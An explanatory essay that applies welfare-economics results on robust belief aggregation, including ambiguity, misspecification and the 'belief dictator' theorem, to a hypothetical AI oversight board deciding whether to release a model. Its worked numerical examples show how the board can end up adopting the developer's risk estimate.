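# Would a cautious AI oversight board end up adopting one developer's risk beliefs?

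## An oversight board, its members' beliefs and its caution

An AI oversight board is a body that decides whether a developer may release an AI model, and on what terms. The board considered here has members from a developer, a government office that evaluates AI models, a university and a civil-society group. They see different evidence and disagree about how likely a model is to do serious harm once it is in use. That disagreement is much of the reason for putting them on the same board, because if all four views enter the decision, no single organisation's error should be able to determine the outcome.

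A result in welfare economics, which studies how to choose on behalf of a group, gives some reason to doubt this. In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) proved that under certain conditions a planner who guards against the possibility that everyone is wrong will adopt one person's belief instead of combining everyone's. The paper, which Mudekereza retitled *Robust Aggregation of Preferences* in a 2026 revision, begins with disagreement about AI. Some experts expect medical advances, others fear job losses, invasions of privacy or human extinction, and a policymaker has to regulate in the meantime.

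A board that behaved like this planner could hear four members and act on the belief of one. This would be most troubling if that member were the developer, which would then in effect supply the risk assessment for its own product while outsiders believed the decision was a joint judgement. Whether a real board would do this depends on what its members believe and want, and on the form its caution takes. The theory defines each of these exactly.

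### States, policies, aims and beliefs

Most of the vocabulary goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who set it out in 1954. A *state* of the world is one complete way that the facts relevant to the decision but unknown to the board might turn out. A *policy* is a course of action whose result depends on the state. The papers call it an "act" and treat it as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The *menu* is the list of policies the board can choose from. In Mudekereza's framework the planner may choose any function from states to outcomes, whereas a real board usually has only a handful of options.

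Suppose a board must decide whether to allow the release of an AI model. In the safe state, the model does no serious harm after release; in the harmful state, it does. The board can choose one of three policies: allow release, allow release with safeguards (such as limits on who may use the model and for what), or hold the model back. Release is worth 10 in the safe state and −100 in the harmful one. Safeguards shrink these values to 6 and −20 because they hinder good uses as well as bad. Holding the model back is worth 0 in either state.

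Those values express the members' *aims*, meaning how they value outcomes, which decision theorists write as a utility function *u*. Only the relative sizes matter, because doubling every number or adding 5 to each would not change any ranking by expected value. In this example, all four members have the same aims. This is unrealistic, since a developer earns money from a release and a civil-society group does not, but it means that any disagreement between them is about facts.

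A *belief* is an assignment of probabilities to the states. With only two states, the probability of harm is enough to specify a belief. The developer puts it at 1%, the government evaluator at 5%, the academic at 10% and the civil-society group at 30%. (Economists tend to call a belief a "model", but this report uses "belief" to avoid confusion with AI models.) The expected value of a policy *f* under a belief *q*, written E_q[u(f)], is the average of the policy's values, each weighted by the probability of its state. For the evaluator, the expected value of release is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5. The table gives the rest, with each member's best policy in bold.

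| Policy | If safe | If harmful | Developer (1%) | Government evaluator (5%) | Academic (10%) | Civil-society group (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −100 | **8.90** | 4.50 | −1.00 | −23.00 |
| Release with safeguards | 6 | −20 | 5.74 | **4.70** | **3.40** | −1.80 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The numbers are fictitious and not based on any estimate of real AI risk. In this example, members with the same aims and the same options split three ways. The developer prefers release, the evaluator and the academic prefer safeguards, and the civil-society group prefers to hold. Release is better than safeguards if the probability of harm is below 1 in 21 (about 4.8%), and safeguards are better than holding if it is below 3 in 13 (about 23%). The evaluator's estimate is just above the first threshold, so a small downward revision would lead it to prefer release. The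 academic's estimate is far from both thresholds.

So far each member has had a single number, but few people who think about AI risk would defend an exact figure. An evaluator might say "about 5%, but I could not rule out 2% or 10%". Its *belief set*, the beliefs it treats as plausible, is then everything from 2% to 10%. Its *reference belief*, the one it thinks is the best approximation, is 5%. Mudekereza describes each member of a society as having a reference belief and also considering others near it, in case they capture something the reference belief has missed.

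### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

A member with a belief set is unsure of the odds themselves, unlike a gambler at a fair roulette wheel, who knows them. Daniel Ellsberg's standard illustration of this difference uses two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn holds 50 of each colour, and the second holds them in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays $100 if you draw the colour you named. Betting on the first urn involves only *risk*, because you know the odds but not which ball will come out. Betting on the second adds *ambiguity*, because you do not know the odds either.

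Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the first urn whether they had to bet on red or on black. No single belief about the second urn can explain both choices. Someone who avoids it on red must think red has a probability below one half there, and someone who avoids it on black must think the same of black, but the two probabilities must add up to one. This pattern is called *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown probabilities beyond any dislike of risk. A minority preferred the second urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable. Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake is still disputed. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, holds that it is defensible even for a fully rational person, at least when the stakes are high enough. The stakes of an AI oversight board's decisions presumably would be.

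Even with the second urn, we know what the possible mixtures are. It holds between 0 and 100 red balls, so one of 101 mixtures must be the true one. But if the description of the urn is wrong and some of the balls are green, all 101 mixtures are wrong, and weighing them against each other more carefully won't help. This is called *misspecification*, which means that none of the beliefs under consideration is correct.

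Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, created a laboratory version of this with decks of red and black cards. The first deck involved only risk, because the share of black cards was either 25% or 75%, with equal chances. The second added ambiguity, because the share was again 25% or 75% but the players did not know the chances. The third added misspecification, because the deck had one of those two shares with a probability of at least one half, but might have had some other share. The players treated the three decks differently. The paper also draws a parallel with expert advice that closely fits an oversight board. Each expert's probability, taken by itself, describes a risk, doubt about which expert to rely on is ambiguity, and the possibility that none of them is right is misspecification.

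All four board members may have based their estimates on the same laboratory tests, and the harm may come from a use that those tests did not cover. The right figure could then be 50%, higher than any member has proposed, or it could be lower than the developer's.

One might object that a single AI release happens only once, so there is no "right" probability for the members to miss. Formenti answers that calling a belief correct describes the decision maker's own attitude to evidence. Someone who faces only ambiguity expects that enough further evidence would convince her of one of the beliefs in her set, while someone who fears misspecification does not commit even to that expectation.

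### The worst-case rule

How should a board choose when it has a set of beliefs, Q, instead of one? A cautious answer is to score each policy by its lowest expected value over the set, and then to pick the policy with the highest score:

V(f|Q) = min over q in Q of E_q[u(f)]

This is the *worst-case rule*. Economists call it maxmin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preference in 1989. It accounts for the choices between Ellsberg's urns. If the unknown urn could hold any mixture, the lowest expected payoff from betting on either colour is $0, while the same bet on the known urn has an expected payoff of $50.

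The rule turns the government evaluator's slight preference for safeguards into a clear one. At its reference belief of 5%, the evaluator scores safeguards at 4.7 and release at 4.5. With a belief set from 2% to 10%, both policies have their lowest value at 10%, where safeguards score 3.4 and release scores −1. The larger gap comes entirely from the width of the belief set, since the evaluator has received no bad news about the AI model. If the set shrinks to a single belief, the rule becomes ordinary expected value again.

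Someone who strictly followed the worst-case rule would take a sure dollar over a $100 bet on the unknown urn. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described people in such situations as less extreme, acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, but not expecting the worst.

The rule also gives no weight to probabilities outside the set. If the evaluator's set stops at 10%, the evaluator ignores an 11% probability of harm just as it ignores a 90% one. This can make the rule's guarantees fragile. Maselli (2025), in *Misspecification Averse Preferences*, considers a monopolist who sets a price by the worst-case rule over a set of beliefs about what buyers will pay. The rule guarantees the monopolist a minimum profit, but an arbitrarily small change to the set can reduce that guarantee to zero. The guarantee does not collapse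 in this way if the monopolist also has some fear of misspecification.

### The robust criterion

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, gave an axiomatic basis to a rule that does take account of beliefs outside the set. In its most tractable form, which is the one Mudekereza uses for the planner, it reads:

V(f|Q) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ · min over q in Q of R(p||q) }

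The board scores a policy *f* by considering every possible belief *p*, inside Q or not. For each *p*, it takes the policy's expected value under *p* and adds a penalty, which is zero if *p* is in Q and otherwise depends on how far *p* is from the nearest belief in Q. The score is the lowest of these totals. A large penalty raises a belief's total, so a disastrous belief lowers the score only if it is close enough to something the board finds plausible. Mudekereza pictures an opponent called Nature, who picks the belief that does the most damage to the chosen policy but incurs a larger penalty for picking one further from Q. Cerreia–Vioglio and Hansen's group call the beliefs in Q "structured" because there are substantive reasons for holding them. Beliefs outside Q need no such reasons and are included as a "protective belt".

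The measure of distance, R(p||q), is the *relative entropy* of *p* with respect to *q*. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a state's probability under *p* to its probability under *q*, averaged over all states using the probabilities in *p* as weights. Roughly, it measures how strongly the evidence would count against *q*, on average, if *p* were true. It is zero when the two beliefs are the same, and infinite when a state is possible under *p* but impossible under *q*. From the developer's 1%, the distance to 5% is about 0.04 and the distance to 30% is about 0.78. Unlike an everyday distance, it depends on direction, and from 30% to 1% it is only 0.31.

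The number λ sets how heavily a belief is penalized for its distance from Q. A *smaller* λ means *more* fear of misspecification, because distant beliefs are penalized less and the board has to take them into account. As λ grows without limit, the penalty becomes too large for any belief outside Q to matter, and the board is back to the worst-case rule. A board with an infinite λ can therefore still be very cautious about which belief in Q is right, but it doesn't worry that all of them are wrong.

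The effect shows up even when Q holds only one belief. The criterion then reduces to −λ times the natural logarithm of the expected value, under *q*, of exp(−u(f)/λ). Suppose the board has adopted the developer's 1% and nothing else:

| λ | Release | Release with safeguards | Hold | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no fear of misspecification) | 8.90 | 5.74 | 0 | Release |
| 1,000 | 8.84 | 5.74 | 0 | Release |
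| 50 | 6.14 | 5.66 | 0 | Release |
| 20 | −14.69 | 5.47 | 0 | Release with safeguards |

The switch comes at a λ of about 46. At 20, the belief that fixes the score for release has a probability of harm of 71%, while for safeguards it is under 4%. The gap arises because an unsafeguarded release has so much further to fall, which makes it worth Nature's while to pay for a distant belief. (The values of λ have no meaning apart from the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times as large, λ would have to be ten times as large for the same choices.)

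An oversight board can adopt the developer's risk beliefs entirely and still reject the developer's preferred policy if it is cautious enough. Knowing whose beliefs the board adopts is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

The criterion combines an attitude to ambiguity with an attitude to misspecification. Maselli illustrates the difference with an investor who assumes that a stock's returns follow a normal distribution. The investor faces ambiguity if he doesn't know the mean and variance, and fears misspecification if he suspects that the returns are not normal at all and that crashes are more common than a normal distribution allows. He may be badly worried about misspecification but untroubled by ambiguity. The robust criterion lets the attitude to misspecification vary through λ, but fixes the attitude to ambiguity at its extreme, because the board always uses the least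 favourable belief in Q. Maselli also gives more general rules in which both attitudes can vary. Under these other forms of caution, a board could fear misspecification while being less pessimistic about its own members' beliefs.

The board has a reason to be cautious and use a finite λ even if every member, deciding alone, would have trusted her own estimate. Mudekereza's case for caution is that people may not notice that their beliefs are distorted, and that a planner who relies on those beliefs may choose something harmful that nobody can undo. The argument does not assume that the planner knows more than anyone else. It seems to fit some AI releases, for instance when a developer publishes a model's weights and cannot recall the copies.

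The formula does not specify Q. The board could fill it with all four members' beliefs, only the beliefs that every member finds plausible, or a single number from one member, and the criterion would work equally well in each case.

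## Why a cautious planner may choose one member's belief

The board must choose its belief set Q before it can use the robust criterion to score policies. Mudekereza lets the planner make this choice, and she picks the set that allows her to do best for society. The paper's first theorem is that she then picks a set with a single belief, which belongs to one of the members.

In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, Mudekereza keeps this conclusion but states it a little more guardedly. Beliefs now cannot be combined "under several desiderata", and the planner "prioritizes" robustness, whereas in the earlier version she only sought it. The assumptions and proof described here come from the 2025 version.

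### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes little about the members except that each has aims and a belief set. Unlike the planner, they don't have to fear misspecification. They may dislike ambiguity, enjoy it or be indifferent to it, because only their belief sets matter for the result.

The members must also agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes. The example board meets this condition because all four members prefer a harmless release to a harmful one.

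In its simplest form, the unanimity condition requires the board to prefer one policy to another whenever every member does. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if the members have the same beliefs, a board that meets this condition must judge outcomes by a weighted sum of the members' aims. Later work, including a 1995 paper by Philippe Mongin, showed that this approach fails when the members' beliefs differ as well as their aims.

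Another reason not to want the simple form is that members can agree on an action only because their beliefs differ, which economists call *spurious unanimity*. Suppose the developer and the civil-society group both favour a public trial of the model. The developer expects the trial to go well, while the group expects an accident that would lead to a ban, which it wants. Each would oppose the trial if it held the other's belief, so their agreement is a poor reason for the board to go ahead.

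Mudekereza therefore uses a narrower condition. It covers only policies whose possible outcomes all members value in the same way, and it applies only if each member prefers the policy under every belief in her set. In the example, the members have the same aims, so the condition covers every policy.

Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that the aims of a board that obeys this condition must be a weighted sum of the members' aims, with no negative weights. Every belief in the board's set must be a belief of some member or a *mixture*, meaning a weighted average, of several members' beliefs. Mudekereza builds on this result. In the example, the board may use any probability of harm from 1% to 30%. If it adopted 40%, it would accept a bet that gains 65 if the model is harmful and loses 35 if it is safe. All four members would refuse this bet, because it breaks even at a 35% probability of harm.

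Nothing so far favours any one member's belief. The board could satisfy the unanimity condition by adopting the developer's 1%, by adopting 11.5%, the average of the four estimates, or by keeping the whole range from 1% to 30%. The weights on the members' aims don't restrict this choice, so the board could give zero weight to the developer's aims and still adopt the developer's risk estimate.

What narrows the choice is the *selection rule*. For each permitted set Q, the planner finds the policy with the highest score and records that score:

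W(Q) = max over f of V(f|Q)

She then adopts the set with the highest W(Q). In the paper, f ranges over every conceivable policy, but starting with the three on the example board's menu is easier.

### The proof

The proof has two steps, one about the size of the set and one about mixtures.

Suppose the board's set contains only the developer's 1%, and someone proposes adding the evaluator's 5%. Under the worst-case rule, the board would then judge each option by the less favourable figure. The score for release would fall from 8.9 to 4.5 and the score for safeguards from 5.74 to 4.7, while holding would stay at 0. The best available score would therefore drop from 8.9 to 4.7. Adding a belief can never raise a score, because the lowest number in a list cannot go up when the list gets longer.

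The robust criterion behaves in the same way. A larger set brings some outside beliefs closer to Q and so reduces the penalties on them, while no penalty increases. If Q is contained in Q′, then for every policy f

V(f|Q) ≥ V(f|Q′), and therefore W(Q) ≥ W(Q′)

The board can discard all but one belief from any starting set without lowering its best score, because a single belief always does at least as well as a set that contains it.

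That single belief might still be a mixture, such as the 11.5% average. To rule out any advantage from mixing, recall that with one belief *q* the robust criterion reduces to

V(f|q) = −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)]

The expectation inside the logarithm is linear in *q*, which means that a half-and-half mixture of two beliefs gives a value halfway between theirs. The negative of a logarithm is convex (it curves upwards), so V(f|q) is convex in *q*. In other words, a policy's score under a mixture of beliefs is never higher than the corresponding average of its scores under the separate beliefs. The highest of several convex functions is also convex, so the same holds for the score of the best policy. For members with beliefs q₁, …, qₙ and any weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to one,

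W(Σ wᵢqᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢW(qᵢ) ≤ max over i of W(qᵢ)

The last inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. At least one member's belief therefore does as well as the mixture, which completes the proof. For the 11.5% average in the example, the best policy is safeguards, with an expected value of 3.01. The members' four best values average 4.25, and the largest is the developer's 8.9.

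When the board maximises expected value, the convexity reflects the value of information. Suppose the board thinks the probability of harm is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. If it has to decide now, it will use the average of 3%, allow release and expect a value of 6.7. If it could first learn which figure was right, it would allow release at 1%, for a value of 8.9, and require safeguards at 5%, for a value of 4.7. It could then expect the average of these, 6.8, and the extra 0.1 is the value of the information. Such a board can never expect to do worse by learning more before it acts, so the value it expects under a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the average of the values it expects under each.

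V is convex because relative entropy is jointly convex in *p* and *q*. Mudekereza derives this from convexity in *q* alone, which is not quite enough. V takes a minimum over *p*, and the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex. The theorem also extends to some other measures of distance between beliefs, including the Hellinger and chi-squared divergences.

### Aversion to mixed beliefs

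A planner who fears misspecification has a further reason to dislike mixtures, separate from the value of information. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues state this dislike as an axiom called *model hybridization aversion*. Mudekereza explains that the planner regards a mixture as a statistical artefact with less support than any of the beliefs combined in it. The developer can support 1% with test results, and the civil-society group can support 30% with whatever analysis produced it, but nobody has an analysis that produced the midpoint, 15.5%.

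This dislike shows up even when the policy is fixed. If the board has no fear of misspecification, release is worth 8.9 at 1%, −23 at 30%, and −7.05 at the midpoint of 15.5%, which is the average of the other two values. If the board does fear misspecification, with λ = 100, the scores at 1% and 30% average −14.5, but the score at 15.5% is −17.1. The board penalizes release for relying on a hybrid belief, in addition to any harm that the two original beliefs imply.

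Whether a board should feel this way is debatable. If two members have studied different ways a model could cause harm, an estimate between theirs may reflect more evidence than either does alone. The axiom is more natural for a planner who sees each belief as a developed theory of how the world works than for one who sees each as a noisy estimate of the same quantity.

### Whose belief the example board selects

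Mudekereza's detailed applications concern treatment choice, asset pricing and macroeconomics, but the theorem is easy to apply to the example board. The table shows the score of the best policy under each member's belief, for three values of λ.

| λ | Developer (1%) | Government evaluator (5%) | Academic (10%) | Civil-society group (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | **8.9** (release) | 4.7 (safeguards) | 3.4 (safeguards) | 0 (hold) |
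| 100 | **8.0** (release) | 4.5 (safeguards) | 3.1 (safeguards) | 0 (hold) |
| 20 | **5.5** (safeguards) | 3.5 (safeguards) | 1.3 (safeguards) | 0 (hold) |

The developer's belief scores highest in every row, so the board adopts it each time. With λ = 100, the board then allows release, which scores about 8.0 against 5.7 for safeguards. With λ = 20, the developer is still the belief dictator, but the board requires safeguards, as the evaluator and the academic would have done themselves.

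An outsider could not easily detect the developer's influence from such a decision. If the board required safeguards, it would seem to have sided with the evaluator and the academic, or to have compromised, even though it had used neither of their estimates. It might have decided differently about a release with less at stake.

All three policies turn out at least as well if the model is safe as if it is harmful. On any menu with this property, a lower probability of harm raises each policy's score or leaves it unchanged, whatever the value of λ. The board therefore selects the lowest estimate, whichever member holds it. If the evaluator's tests had led it to an estimate of 0.5%, the evaluator would have been the belief dictator instead of the developer.

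The quality of the evidence for the lowest estimate also makes no difference. A developer that understood the rule could secure its position by stating a lower figure than it believed, because the rule includes no check for honesty.

Adding a policy option can change which member's belief the board adopts. Suppose the board may also withhold the model and fund defences against similar models from other developers. This policy is worth −1 in the safe state, because the defences prove unnecessary, and 40 in the harmful state, because they prevent damage. The civil-society group, which puts the probability of the harmful state at 30%, expects 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 40 = 11.3 from it. That exceeds the developer's 8.9, so the board now adopts the group's belief and funds the defences, even though no one has learned anything new about the AI model or changed their mind about the risk.

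Whoever writes the list of policies the board considers therefore has some control over whose belief it adopts. A developer would benefit from a list limited to ways of releasing its model, while a civil-society group would benefit from adding policies that work well if the model turns out to be dangerous. Examining the list could help outsiders judge whether a board is likely to adopt the developer's belief.

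Even with the new policy available, the board's choice depends on how much it fears misspecification, with a lower λ meaning more fear. With λ = 100, the group's belief still wins, by 9.6 to 8.0. With λ = 20, it scores only 5.1, and the board goes back to the developer's belief, which scores 5.5 with safeguards. The switch comes at a λ of about 22.5. In this case, greater fear moves the board from the most alarmed member's belief to the least alarmed member's, because the defences are useful in a state that even the group gives only a 30% chance, and a board with a low λ worries that the chance may be smaller.

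So far each member has had a single probability. If members have belief sets instead, the theorem implies only that the chosen belief lies in some member's set, not that it is that member's reference belief, or best estimate. Suppose the developer's reference belief is 1% and its set runs from 0.5% to 2%. On the original menu, the board would then prefer 0.5%, at which release is worth 9.45, to 1%.

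An unsure member can become the dictator by accident. If the evaluator trusts its tests so little that its set runs from 0.2% to 15%, the board will adopt 0.2%, a figure the evaluator merely could not rule out. Mudekereza finds the opposite for boards limited to shared beliefs, where more confident members receive more weight.

### Unlimited menus and ties

The selection rule can't distinguish between belief sets if the menu contains every conceivable policy, as it does in the 2025 paper. The menu then includes every function from states to outcomes, and some of these give the same outcome in every state. If the best possible outcome is worth 10, one of these policies is worth 10 whether the model is safe or harmful. It scores 10 under every belief set and with every λ, and no policy can score higher. W(Q) is therefore 10 for every Q, so the planner has no reason to choose the developer's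 belief over the civil-society group's, or a single belief over the full set.

The same problem arises if there is no best outcome. If the values of outcomes approach a limit without reaching it, or grow without end, the scores of the constant policies do the same under every belief. Read literally, the rule does not single out any belief, and the theorem is true only in the weak sense that some member's belief is among the many equally good choices.

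The natural reply is that no board has such a menu, because nobody can guarantee that an AI model will bring all its benefits and do no harm. If someone could, there would be little need for an oversight board. Both steps of the proof work for any menu, so the result still holds for the short list of policies that a board can carry out. I think this reply succeeds, but it has a drawback.

 The importance of a short menu makes the identity of the belief dictator depend on which policies happen to be available.

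The unanimity condition, however, works only with a long list of policies. On the three-policy menu, the members disagree about how to rank every pair of policies, so the condition would not stop the board from adopting a probability of 99%. It limits the board to the range of the members' probabilities only because the board must also rank imaginary policies, such as the bet that pays 65 or loses 35. The theorem therefore suits a board that can compare many policies in principle but has only a few to choose from. This assumption is fairly reasonable, since people can usually say how they would rank bets that nobody has offered them.

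Ties can also occur on a short menu. Mudekereza writes that the best set must contain a single belief, but proves only that a single belief does at least as well as a larger set. In the example, if λ is below about 4.7, the board is so fearful that its best policy is to hold the model back even at the developer's 1%. Holding is worth 0 under every belief, so all four members' beliefs tie, along with every mixture and every larger set. A board this cautious has no belief dictator because its decision doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

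A tie between a mixture and the best member's belief is always of this kind. A tie requires both inequalities in the proof to be equalities, so some policy must have the same top score under every belief in the mixture. With only two states, such a policy must have the same value in both, as holding does. The board could then choose that policy under the mixture or under any of the beliefs in it. The tie weakens the theorem's wording, but it would not give the other members any more influence over the decision.

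Ties between members can matter more. If the defences were worth 32 in the harmful state instead of 40, the civil-society group would expect 8.9 from them, the same as the developer expects from release. The selection rule would then allow the board to adopt either belief, even though one leads it to release the model and the other to withhold it. A compromise at the midpoint of 15.5% would be worth only about 4.1, so the board would still have to side with one of them.

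### A conflict between unanimity and caution

The unanimity condition was supposed to prevent the board from overriding a unanimous preference when all members have the same aims, but a board with a finite λ can still do so. Consider another AI model, whose release is worth 100 if it is safe and −200 if it is harmful. Even the civil-society group, which puts the chance of harm at 30%, expects a gain of 10, so all four members prefer release to holding. A board with the developer's belief and λ = 20 gives release a score of about −108 and holds the model back.

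In one 2025 version of the paper, Mudekereza tries to reconcile the two with a lemma stating that the robust criterion never scores a policy below its lowest expected value over Q. The lemma has the inequality backwards. Nature can always pick a belief inside Q without penalty, so the score is never above the lowest expected value. It is often far below, as it was for release under the developer's belief with λ = 20. Another 2025 version distinguishes the beliefs that the planner finds most plausible from a wider set that represents her rankings of policies.

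The theorem still holds if the unanimity condition limits only which beliefs the board may find plausible, not its final decisions, because both steps of the proof use only that limit. Applying the condition only to beliefs is defensible for a board meant to be more careful than its members. But such a board could not claim that it always respects its members' unanimous judgement, and it would need another reason to restrict itself to their range of beliefs.

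### Choosing the most favourable belief

A more basic problem is that the board adopts the belief it would most like to be true. It settles on 1% because its best policy is worth more at 1% than at any other permitted figure, and it doesn't consider how good the evidence for 1% is. This looks like wishful thinking, which is strange for a planner meant to be cautious.

If λ is infinite, the selection rule cancels the worst-case rule. The board first reduces Q to the one belief that makes its best policy look most attractive, so it has only that belief to consider when it looks for the worst case. It ends up with the same policy as an ambiguity-loving board that kept every member's belief and scored each policy by its *highest* expected value.

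Mudekereza defends small belief sets by arguing that a planner who dislikes uncertainty benefits from precision. If she keeps several beliefs, the one that determines a policy's score may change from policy to policy, and her judgements become very sensitive to the possible outcomes. A single belief avoids this problem. One could add that every belief in the members' range has already met the unanimity condition, so the planner has no agreed grounds for rejecting any of them. Her fear of misspecification also protects her against a wrong choice.

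The protection works with λ = 20, when the board switches to safeguards, but it depends on a low λ. With λ = 100, Nature's penalty for moving from 1% to 30% is about 78. The expected value of release at 30% is −23, so the total is about 55, far above release's score of 8.0. The possibility of a 30% risk therefore has no effect on the score, even though one of the four members thinks 30% is the best estimate available.

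The argument for precision also gives no reason to prefer 1% to 30%, since each is a single number. The board chooses between them by how well it could do if each were true. If a release became more profitable, or a new policy became available, the board might therefore change its estimate of the risk even though the risk had not changed. In *Belief Aggregation Under Costly Information*, Mudekereza (2026) instead has a planner settle beliefs separately from values and look at how the members formed their beliefs. That paper gives grounds for keeping only the beliefs that all the members share.

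Shrinking the set can also remove doubts that every member has. Suppose all four members have the same belief set, from 1% to 10%. None of them is sure that release is better than safeguards, because safeguards are better at the upper end. Under the selection rule, the board adopts 1% alone and becomes sure that release is better, even though it has received no evidence.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study a principle that would forbid this. The principle is a counterpart to the unanimity condition and concerns what the members leave undecided. One version covers policies on which the members' aims agree. It requires that if no member finds one policy better than another under all her plausible beliefs, the board should not do so either. If the members all have the same belief set, the board must then keep the whole set. The principle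 has less effect when each member has a single number, as in the original example, because the developer is then sure that release is better and the board may be sure of it too.

Caution may also account for only part of the theorem. The step about mixtures holds even for a board with no ambiguity aversion or fear of misspecification. If a board maximises ordinary expected value and has to adopt one probability between 1% and 30%, the selection rule will still lead it to adopt the developer's 1%, for the same reason as before. Caution is needed only to show that one belief does at least as well as a larger set.

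In Mudekereza's defence, a planner who maximises expected value would not normally use such a rule. She would form her probability from the evidence and then look for the best policy. A planner has to choose which set to adopt if she is willing to work with sets, usually because she is cautious. A finite λ also makes her dislike mixtures, unlike an expected-value planner. But these attitudes lead to a dictatorship only when combined with the selection rule, which a cautious board could refuse to use.

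The most direct alternative would be to require the board to keep the members' entire range of beliefs, but Mudekereza finds that this does not lead the planner to combine their beliefs either.

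## What happens when the board keeps every member's belief

A board that must weigh all four of its members' estimates, rather than choose among them, cannot settle on the developer's 1% alone. Whether this helps depends on how the board uses the estimates.

### Ranking policies under every belief

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from finance, where people with conflicting beliefs trade against each other. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) introduces it with a bet about a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural down, and Bob is 90% sure that it is artificial. They bet $100, but to settle the bet they must cut the pillow open, and the winner must pay $50 for a new one. Each expects to gain $35, so under the ordinary unanimity condition the bet counts as an improvement. But the $100 only passes from one man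 to the other, so a planner who doesn't know what the filling is can still see that the bet leaves them $50 poorer together.

Their *belief-neutral* criterion generalizes the example. The planner treats every member's belief as reasonable, along with every mixture of those beliefs that fits the statistics all sides accept. She ranks one policy above another only if it does at least as well under all of these beliefs and better under at least one.

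The example board could use this criterion to reject some policies. Suppose the developer proposes cheaper safeguards, worth 6.2 if the model is safe and −60 if it is harmful. At a 1% probability of harm, their expected value is 5.54, against 5.74 for the original safeguards, and at 30% they do far worse. Expected value changes linearly with the probability, so the cheaper safeguards are also worse at every probability in between, and the board can reject them without deciding who is right about the risk.

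However, the criterion cannot rank any two of the three original policies. At 1%, release is best, safeguards second and holding worst, but at 30% the order reverses. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that the criterion will sometimes fail to rank options. This happens in the pillow bet if Bob thinks the pillow is poisonous, because destroying it might then benefit the public. In such cases, they advise the planner not to intervene in the market.

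For an oversight board, what the advice not to intervene means depends on the law. It means release if a developer may release a model unless the board objects, and presumably holding the model back if the developer needs the board's permission. Whoever wrote that default into the board's charter would therefore have decided whether the model is released.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume the planner knows that psychological biases have distorted some of the beliefs, and they mostly set aside disagreements that come from different information. But members of an oversight board see different evidence, so they might do better to share it before anyone treats their estimates as fixed.

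### Conditions that force the board to keep every belief

The belief-neutral criterion is a special case of a more general framework. Mudekereza builds on a theorem that Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) proved in *Robust Social Decisions*. The theorem confines the board to its members' beliefs and mixtures of them, but allows a wide choice within those limits. In one of the paper's examples, the French government puts the probability of severe global warming under some policy at 10% to 30%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. The European Commission may then use the whole range from 10% to 60% or any single figure within it, including 35%, which neither government finds plausible. A wider range leaves more policies that no alternative beats under every belief, which gives the board more discretion. On the example board, the full range from 1% to 30% leaves all three policies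 in contention.

A board that has to reach a decision therefore needs a further rule, and the worst-case rule is the usual candidate. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, studied a planner who follows this rule on behalf of people who each have a single probability. They imposed two unanimity conditions. The first requires the planner to follow unanimous preferences between policies that depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The second requires that if everyone thinks one event at least as likely as another, the planner should be at least as willing to bet on it. Together, these conditions imply that the planner uses a weighted sum of the members' aims and a belief set containing only mixtures of their beliefs. That set could still consist of the developer's 1% alone.

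Alon and Gayer add another condition, *Social Ambiguity Avoidance*, for planners who should not discard anyone's belief. If even one member would rather bet on an event whose probability everyone agrees on than on some other event, the planner must too. The developer would rather bet on a 2% lottery than on the model being harmful, so the board must do the same, even though the other three members disagree. The same holds for any lottery with a chance of winning above 1%, so the lowest probability of harm in the board's set cannot exceed 1%. Likewise, the civil-society group would rather bet on a 71% lottery than on the model being safe, so the highest probability of harm must be at least 30%, and the board has to keep the whole range from 1% to 30%.

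In *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, Li (2022) gets the same belief set from a single condition. The planner must prefer policy *f* to policy *g* if, under some reasonable belief, *g* is worth less to every member than *f* is worth under any reasonable belief. In the example, holding is worth 0 under every belief and safeguards are worth −1.8 under the civil-society group's belief, so the board must prefer holding, whatever the other members think of safeguards.

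Alon and Gayer's planner must know who holds which belief, but Li's needs only a list of the beliefs, without names. With Li's planner, board members could therefore submit their estimates anonymously. That might protect them from pressure, but one estimate could still decide the outcome.

The principle that a board should leave undecided whatever its members leave undecided would also protect every member's doubts. But *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* proves that if the principle extends to policies on which the members' aims conflict, a board can satisfy it only by ignoring some members' aims, even if all the members have the same belief set.

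### Why mixtures change nothing

Mudekereza's second proposition concerns a planner who keeps every belief and uses the robust criterion. It compares a set containing only the members' own beliefs with a set that also contains all their mixtures, and shows that every policy gets the same score from both:

V(f | members' beliefs and all mixtures) = V(f | members' beliefs)

Under the worst-case rule, a policy's worst case always falls on a belief that some member holds. The policy's expected value under a mixture of beliefs is an average of its expected values under those beliefs, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it.

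The same holds with a finite λ. When two beliefs are mixed, the expectation inside the logarithm lies between its values under each belief, so the score also lies between the two scores. At λ = 100, release scores −17.1 under the midpoint belief, compared with 8.0 under the developer's belief and −37.1 under the civil-society group's. The board's dislike of mixtures therefore never makes a mixture the worst case.

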